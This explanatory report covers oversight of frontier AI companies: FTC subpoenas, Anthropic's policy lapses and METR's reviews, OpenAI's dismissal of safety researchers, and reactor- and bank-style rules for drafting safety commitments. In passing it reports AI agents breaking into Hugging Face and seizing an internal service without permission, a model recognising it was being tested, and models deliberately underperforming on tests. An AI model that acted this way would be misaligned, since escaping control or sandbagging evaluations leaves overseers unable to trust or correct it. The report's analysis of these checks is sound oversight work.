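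The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is examining the same kind of claim. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed subpoenas in an inquiry it began that summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The FTC has not announced a finding against either company.

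Under the FTC's standard, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

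A safety framework fits this model less well than a privacy policy does. The FTC would have to show that customers care whether, say, OpenAI monitors a research prototype they will never use. Business customers who connect OpenAI's agents to their own systems might well care. Vague statements are also hard to challenge, because courts treat phrases like "we take safety seriously" as ordinary boasting. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk under consumer law the same way it can under SB 53, by promising less.

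### What complaints miss: New York City's hiring law

The September complaint reached the public because an outside group compared two sets of published documents. New York City has relied on outsiders in this way for longer. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints.

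New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received two complaints about hiring tools during the period covered by a December 2025 audit from the New York State Comptroller. So few complaints are weak evidence that employers were complying. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line about hiring tools never reached the right department.

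Better call handling would help, but the deeper problem is that a rejected applicant rarely knows that software scored her. The law requires employers to tell her, so an employer that ignores the law completely is the least likely to attract a complaint. An employer that publishes no audit or notice can also easily say that the law doesn't apply to it, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many were not covered by it.

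Under SB 53, too, outsiders cannot see what happens inside a company. The Midas Project could see that a system card was missing a tier, but it could not have seen that a test run in June had no suitable monitor. SB 53 does more than New York City's law to bring such facts out. It protects employees who report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But legislators removed contractors from those protections before the bill passed, so a contractor who reports that a monitor is switched off has less protection than an employee who reports the same thing.

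## Who checks whether AI companies follow their own policies

Checking an AI company can involve three questions, each of which needs its own evidence. Suppose the launch manager's company has now written a proper rule that requires staff, before a release, to test the chatbot's knowledge of dangerous biology and install a filter that stops at least 80% of attacks.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What a pass leaves open |
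|---|---|---|
| Did staff follow the procedure? | Dated records of the test and the approval | Whether the filter works |
| Did the safeguard work? | Attacks on the filter by people trying to beat it | Whether stopping 80% is enough |
| Was the standard adequate? | An argument about the harm the other 20% could do | Whether staff will follow the rule next time |

Passing on the first question doesn't answer the third. If the company had set the bar at 8%, staff could meet it at every launch and an auditor would find full compliance. xAI's former limit on lying had this problem, because a model that lied 49% of the time would have complied. Staff can also break a procedure without doing any harm.

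### Anthropic's 2024 review of itself

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed four ways in which it had fallen short.

| Lapse | Anthropic's explanation | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests 3 days after the 3-month limit | The delay produced better tests | The rule: the interval became 6 months |
| It replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy | The new tasks were a stronger test, and the policy was ambiguous about whether it needed amending | The rule: Anthropic removed the ambiguity |
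| Some tests lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's ability | The risk of seriously underestimating the model was low | The practice: staff began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin | No available technique could predict the margin confidently | The rule: Anthropic dropped the number |

The best evidence for reading the episode as loosening is that, in three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule to fit what staff had done. The tests overran the time limit by about 3%, and the company doubled the limit. It also published the review and the new policy on the same day, so outsiders learned of the missed deadline only when it no longer applied. Anthropic, whose conduct was at issue, also answered the second and third questions itself when it judged that all four lapses posed "minimal risk".

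The change to the safety margin has the strongest case for being seen as learning, because keeping the number would have committed staff to a claim they couldn't support. The missing test methods were probably the most serious lapse, since leaving them out could hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic responded to that lapse by changing its practice and keeping the standard as it was.

The longer interval counts as learning only if the extra time improved the tests. Publishing the record of gaps that staff now track would be a simple way to show that it did.

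### The yearly compliance review

Anthropic also promises to commission a third party to review, "on approximately an annual basis", whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

No review results appear to be public. Anthropic's log of policy updates up to May 2026 doesn't mention any, and the policy doesn't require the company to publish them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a review has taken place or what the reviewers found.

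A procedural review could establish facts that outsiders have no other way to learn, such as whether the right people approved a model before its release or whether someone investigated every staff complaint. The results would also be easy to publish, because a list of commitments marked "met" or "not met" would reveal very little about the training methods that Anthropic has good reasons to keep confidential.

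### When a Risk Report needs an outside reviewer

Anthropic's Risk Reports can get a deeper kind of check. Outside reviewers assess the quality of the reasoning, the level of risk and the company's redactions, which brings in the second and third questions. Anthropic must obtain such a review in two situations:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with it.
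- The Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. It has had this power since April 2026.

The first condition is partly circular because Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. If it wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold for automated research, it is not required to bring in the reviewer who might catch the mistake. The Trust's power is a remedy, but thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used it for the August report.

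The rules for a mandatory review are fairly strict. The Trust must approve the reviewer. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone there. Anthropic must send the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, but Anthropic can release a model without waiting for their comments.

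### METR's reviews in 2026

METR has done most of the published reviews. In a pilot, METR (2025) read unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk and got more evidence in writing and in conversation. At least four reviews followed in 2026.

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Main weakness as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | The model had been public for weeks |
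| 8 May | Automated research, February Risk Report | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | It came over two months after the report |
| 20 October | Misalignment, August Risk Report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto publication |
| 5 November | Automated research, August Risk Report | The private report and extensive non-public data | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the accompanying assessment |

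In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It identified minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that the model's ability to recognise a test had made the results less reliable. The missed misbehaviour bears on the second question, since the assessment exists to catch it.

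METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A review before the launch would not have had that evidence, but it could have affected the launch.

The May review shows that a company can do what its policy requires and still make a weak case. Anthropic published its February Risk Report as its policy required, so a procedural reviewer would have marked that commitment as met. But METR (2026) did not think the section on automated research adequately supported its conclusion. The evidence listed in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also shows how much such a review depends on staff who are willing to answer questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards, so the criticism seems to have had some effect on the text.

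#### The August report and the factor of two

By the time of its August report, Anthropic had nearly reached its threshold of doubling the pace of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

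The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, which readers most needed to know. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If that threshold is the one defining a highly capable model, as the factor of two suggests, then Anthropic may have been obliged to get an outside review that its own rating made optional. The review took place anyway because Anthropic had invited METR to do it.

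METR published its review five days before the securities filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met, so the review and legal liability may both have contributed to that declaration. Outside review will become mandatory if a later Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the report is significantly redacted.

The two reviews of the August report also show how much access matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the report. Anthropic didn't use its veto and removed nothing. A reviewer who sees only the report can find weak steps in the company's argument but can't easily find evidence that the company left out.

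METR had far more data for the November work, but readers got less of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material, which is much better than disclosing nothing. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when other experts would most want to examine it themselves.

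### Outside access at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The board committee at OpenAI and the internal councils at Google DeepMind can see confidential material and act on it quickly, but they are part of the company they check.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier projects. The report addressed the danger of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents operate without the company's permission, and METR expected these to become substantially more robust in the following months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. METR's forecast looks good in hindsight, but METR worked at the companies' invitation, and its forecast doesn't oblige them to monitor anything. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Under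 this arrangement, METR has periodic rather than continuous access to Google.

Anthropic went further in October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but it can no longer veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

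OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September, Sam Altman called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea". OpenAI and Anthropic then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which puts it near the bottom of the obligation scale.

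### Staff reports and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can notice a breach long before any review begins. At Anthropic, staff can report a suspected violation anonymously and choose who receives the report. The options include an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer and, if the report is about that officer, must include a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect the reporter from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

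These channels mostly help answer the first question, because they only cover violations of the policy. Some employees have also wanted a way to raise concerns outside the company. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes an open letter from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, about half of whom signed anonymously. They asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

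On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Their jobs included dealing with outside evaluators. OpenAI said an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

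The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers maintain in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He says he was told he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang's case seems different. By her account, she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes.

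*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article critical of OpenAI, describes the dismissals as punishment for sharing information with evaluators. That may be true of Korbak and Balesni, but it doesn't clearly fit Wang's case. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff share with evaluators, who see material that could help rivals or attackers. A company without that control will probably show evaluators less.

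Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing what an evaluator needs. The dispute depends on whether OpenAI had clearly told its staff what they could share with METR and who had to approve it. OpenAI could publish that rule without revealing any secrets, which would support its account if the rule was clear. If there was no rule, the researchers were working at their own risk.

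Whoever is right, the dismissals will probably make the next person in Korbak's position more cautious. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's handling of the matter has already discouraged open disagreement about safety. California's whistleblower protections may not help much, because talking to METR doesn't count as reporting to the attorney general or through an internal channel.

### The state of independent auditing

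When Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them.

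Gyges is right about authority. METR's published reviews have so far influenced what the public knows and how Anthropic words its reports, but none is known to have stopped a launch. The criticism of METR's independence is fair but looks weaker after November, because METR published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules also exclude the closest relationships, though not ordinary friendships.

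Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits of leading AI companies. AVERI doesn't aim to carry out the audits itself, but works on the standards and policies that auditors would need.

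Those standards are the hardest part. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with rules that the company didn't write. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She thinks standards can't develop while everyone relies on opaque judgement, which is a good argument against redacting most of the evidence behind a verdict.

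Her objection applies mainly to the third question and to parts of the second. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to check whether a test finished on time, whether a monitor was running or who approved a release. Companies could therefore publish audits that answer the first question now, even though it is the least informative of the three.

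## How to write a commitment that staff can carry out and outsiders can test

US nuclear power plants operate under rules that turn a broad goal, keeping the reactor safe, into instructions for whoever is on shift. Each plant's licence contains these rules, and a typical one has four parts:

- A limiting condition for operation sets the lowest equipment performance at which the plant can run safely.
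- A required action tells staff what to do if the plant doesn't meet that condition.
- A completion time limits how long they may take. The clock starts when someone discovers the problem, according to NRC's *Completion Times*, a text from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US plants.
- A surveillance requirement is a test that staff repeat at set intervals to find out whether the plant still meets the condition.

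### A reactor's leak limit

One such rule limits how much cooling water a reactor may leak. The version below comes from the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, a 2021 template that plants of one common design adapt for their own licences.

| Leak | Limit | What staff must do above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Through the pipes and vessel walls that hold the water under pressure | None | Isolate the leaking part within 4 hours |
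| From an unknown source | 1 gallon a minute | Reduce the leak within 4 hours |
| From a known source | 10 gallons a minute | Reduce the leak within 4 hours |
| Into the secondary water circuit, through any one steam generator | 150 gallons a day | Begin shutting down, with no time allowed for repair |

If staff miss the four-hour repair deadline, they must stop the nuclear reaction within the next six hours and bring the reactor to a cooler shutdown state within twelve. For a leak discovered at noon, the deadlines are 4 p.m. for the repair, 10 p.m. for stopping the reaction and 4 a.m. for reaching the cooler state. The supervisor doesn't have to judge whether the leak is "unacceptable" or whether a rival plant leaks more.

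The limit for a leak from an unknown source is ten times stricter than for one from a known source, presumably because staff who can't find a leak can't rule out a serious crack. In a review plan, the NRC (1981) tells its reviewers to check that known leaks can't mask unknown ones. OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-5.3-Codex, when it treated an ability as absent even though it couldn't measure that ability well.

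Two general provisions cover situations that company frameworks tend to leave open. If staff don't do a test on time, the plant normally counts as having failed it. If the plant fails a condition and no listed action fits, staff must, within an hour, start preparing to shut it down.

The rules also allow for ordinary delays. Staff may extend a test interval by 25%, so a test due every 72 hours can wait up to 90. If they discover they missed a test, they get at least 24 hours to do it before the plant counts as having failed, provided they reasonably expect it to pass. The NRC chose that period after considering planning, staff availability and the time a test takes. In 2024 Anthropic overran its old three-month interval by three days, well within the roughly three weeks that a 25% allowance would have given it.

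### Effective challenge in banking

Deciding whether a complicated model is good enough takes much more judgement than reading a leak rate. Banks have to make this decision about the statistical models they use to approve loans and estimate losses. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the models changed.

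The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) explains that people who challenge a model need the right incentives, so they should generally not have built the model, use it or have a stake in whether it passes. They also need the competence to find its faults and the influence to be heard, including explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or limit its use very tightly until it had fixed them.

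The regulators also warned that people who use a model rarely question results that favour them. At an AI company, a launch team will probably look much harder for mistakes in a failed safety test than in a passed one, even if everyone on the team is honest.

Influence is hard to see from outside, but the guidance suggests looking for cases in which a bank changed a model because of a challenge. An AI company could publish the number of launches that its reviewers delayed or altered. A count of zero over several years would be a reason to look more closely, though every launch might have been sound. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may well have the competence, but its influence is doubtful because the chief executive can decide without it.

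The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new guidance still defines effective challenge by expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. But it sets no "enforceable standards", and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or makes a bank unsafe. The new guidance also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validation is complete, with controls such as limits on its use.

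The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it tells banks to choose suitable controls for them. An opinion article in American Banker objects that this leaves banks to solve many of the problems themselves. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes the new text as more concise and less specific about how banks should carry out their duties. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". Effective challenge is still a good design for AI companies to copy, but US bank regulators now do less to enforce it.

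### Redrafting an invented clause

Suppose the launch manager's company starts with this clause: "We will not release a model with dangerous biological knowledge without appropriate safeguards." The table shows how to improve it in nine stages. The additions form the new rule when read from top to bottom. The clause and all the names and numbers in the additions are invented.

| Stage | Words added | Evasion it closes | Evasion it leaves open |
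|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "This rule applies to every new or changed model, in every mode, before anyone outside the testing team uses it." | Calling a new model an update, or a release a preview | Deciding that the model's knowledge isn't "dangerous" |
| Threshold | "A model that scores 50% or more on biology test B needs a filter that stops at least 80% of the attacks in set C." | Calling any filter "appropriate" | Treating an unclear or missing result as a pass |
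| Default | "If a result is missing, or its margin of error includes the limit, staff assume the worse outcome." | Using doubt as a reason to launch | Launching because nobody had the job of judging the result |
| Decider and deputy | "The head of safety decides whether a model meets this rule. If she is away, the head of security decides." | Claiming later that nobody in particular decided | Pressing the decider to read the results generously |
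| Veto | "The head of testing may also refuse a launch, and only the board may overrule her." | Getting a launch through by persuading one person | Letting the filter deteriorate after the launch |
| Deadline | "Staff retest the filter every 7 days. If it fails, they repair it within 24 hours of finding out or take the model offline." | Promising a repair that never comes | Misstating when staff found out |
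| Record | "Staff log every result, decision and reason within an hour, in a log that nobody can edit." | Changing the date or the reason afterwards | Setting the rule aside for an important launch |
| Waiver | "The board may waive one requirement for one model for up to 14 days, with written reasons. It may not renew the waiver." | Informal or permanent exceptions | Keeping waivers secret, or rewriting the rule |
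| Notice | "The company tells the state regulator of every waiver, overruled refusal and missed deadline within 3 days, and of any change to this rule 30 days in advance." | Hiding an exception or weakening the rule overnight | Relying on a regulator that doesn't act, or a test that misses the danger |

The clause has grown from 13 words to about 190. The words "in every mode" would have settled most of xAI's dispute over its coding model. The veto applies the banking idea, so it works only if the head of testing doesn't report to the people who want the launch and her bonus doesn't depend on it. The head of security needs the same independence, because otherwise the launch team could wait until the head of safety is away.

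The default can require the filter even when a chatbot scores below the 50% limit. Suppose the new chatbot scores 46% on a biology test with 400 questions. The margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the true score could be from 41% to 51%. Because that range includes the limit, the chatbot needs the filter.

The testers then try 100 attacks, and the filter stops 83. With so few attacks, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the true rate could be as low as 76%. The filter therefore fails, even though 83% is above the required rate. The launch manager can ask the engineers to improve the filter or ask for a larger test. If the testers try 1,600 attacks and the filter again stops 83%, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. The low end is then 81%, so the filter passes.

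This rule gives the launch team a reason to want a thorough test, because a small test is harder to pass. But the margin accounts only for chance in which attacks the testers drew. It doesn't account for new kinds of attack outside the set, which are usually the bigger worry.

### Where the reactor comparison breaks down

Reactor rules depend on knowledge that AI companies don't have. The NRC's template draws on experience from many plants with similar designs, and a gallon of leaked water means much the same at each one. Some plants can extend a seven-day repair deadline, up to a limit of 30 days, by calculating how much risk the delay adds. An AI company could copy the 30-day limit, but it lacks the failure data for the calculation.

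Aviation regulators have similar knowledge. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Nobody can estimate the equivalent figure for a chatbot and biological weapons, so the 50% and 80% in the invented clause are much less certain than they look, even if staff can measure them accurately.

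Unlike a leak, a model might deliberately underperform on a test. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer warn that company frameworks make too little allowance for dangerous abilities that a test misses. They also argue that people in mature industries assume they have overlooked something important, whereas AI companies mostly guard against the dangers they have already thought of. A very precise clause could make this worse if people treat passing test B as proof that the model is safe.

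Tests also go out of date, as several of OpenAI's already have, so a threshold needs an expiry date, just as a waiver does. For example, test B could lapse after six months unless the head of testing confirms in writing that it still works. If it lapsed, every model would need the filter until she confirmed it, so the launch team would have a reason to keep the test up to date.

Reactor rules change too; for example, an industry group, TSTF, proposed clarifying what staff must do about leaks through the pressure boundary. But a plant needs the NRC's approval to change the rules in its licence, and must follow the old ones until then. The 30 days' notice in the invented clause is much weaker, because the regulator would learn of a change but couldn't refuse it.

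### The costs of precise rules

A fixed deadline can lead to hurried tests. Reactor rules reduce this risk with the 25% allowance and the extra time for a missed test. An AI company could use both for routine retests of a model that has recently passed. It shouldn't use them before a first release, because there is no earlier result to rely on and the company can delay the launch if testers need more time.

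Pressure to report a result just below the threshold is harder to deal with. If a score of 49% allows a launch on Friday and 51% requires six weeks of work on a filter, everyone involved will hope for 49%. Anthropic cited this kind of pressure when it dropped its promise to pause.

Staff can give in to this pressure without falsifying anything. A model whose true score is exactly at the limit has roughly an even chance of scoring below it on any one run. If testers run the test three times and report the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below the limit rises to about 88% (1 − 0.5³). The company should therefore decide before testing how many times to run the test, how to combine the scores and how to count refusals. The default in the invented clause also helps, because a score of 49% wouldn't be low enough to avoid the filter.

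Less abrupt consequences would further reduce the pressure. A reactor with a leak goes through a series of shutdown states, each with its own deadline. An AI company could likewise restrict a model in stages, first to trusted customers and then to testers only. After a doubtful score, the launch team would lose some customers for a few weeks instead of the whole product, so the testers would have less reason to hope for a particular number.

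Rigid rules will also sometimes block a harmless model. Missing Friday's launch may cost the company a lot of money, and the filter may turn out to have been unnecessary. The waiver covers some of these cases, but a board that expects to grant one every month has probably set the threshold badly. The 2011 banking guidance similarly says that when staff frequently override a model's output, the model often needs revision.

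These drawbacks are usually worth accepting for severe harms, which a company may be unable to undo. They are harder to justify for minor risks, where a vague standard and a sensible manager may work just as well with far fewer drawbacks.

### What a company can fix in advance

Uncertainty about AI mainly affects the thresholds. A company that is unsure of the number in test B can still name a decision-maker and a deputy, give someone a veto, keep a log, put an expiry date on waivers and promise to notify a regulator. It can also decide in advance that missing results count as failures.

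Much of the work on thresholds can happen early too. Campos and colleagues recommend that before the final training run, developers set their risk tolerance, work out how a model could cause harm, choose paired thresholds for risks and safeguards, and predict which safeguards the model will need. Developers then still have to measure the finished model and look for unexpected dangers. The company can revise a threshold later, but it then has to explain the change from the earlier figure.

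The search for unexpected dangers needs its own default action, like the reactor rule for situations that no listed action fits. For example, a company could write, "If a model does something serious that no rule covers, staff pause the activity within an hour, and only the head of safety may restart it." OpenAI's staff could have used such a rule on 5 July, when they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. "Serious" is vague, but a pause causes little enough disruption that staff can interpret the word broadly.

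A company can also set aside money for a pause. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic once promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to stop training, and later removed that promise from its policy. A company can build a reserve before anyone agrees on how dangerous a model is. Without a reserve, the head of testing may have to choose between refusing a launch and letting the company meet its payroll.
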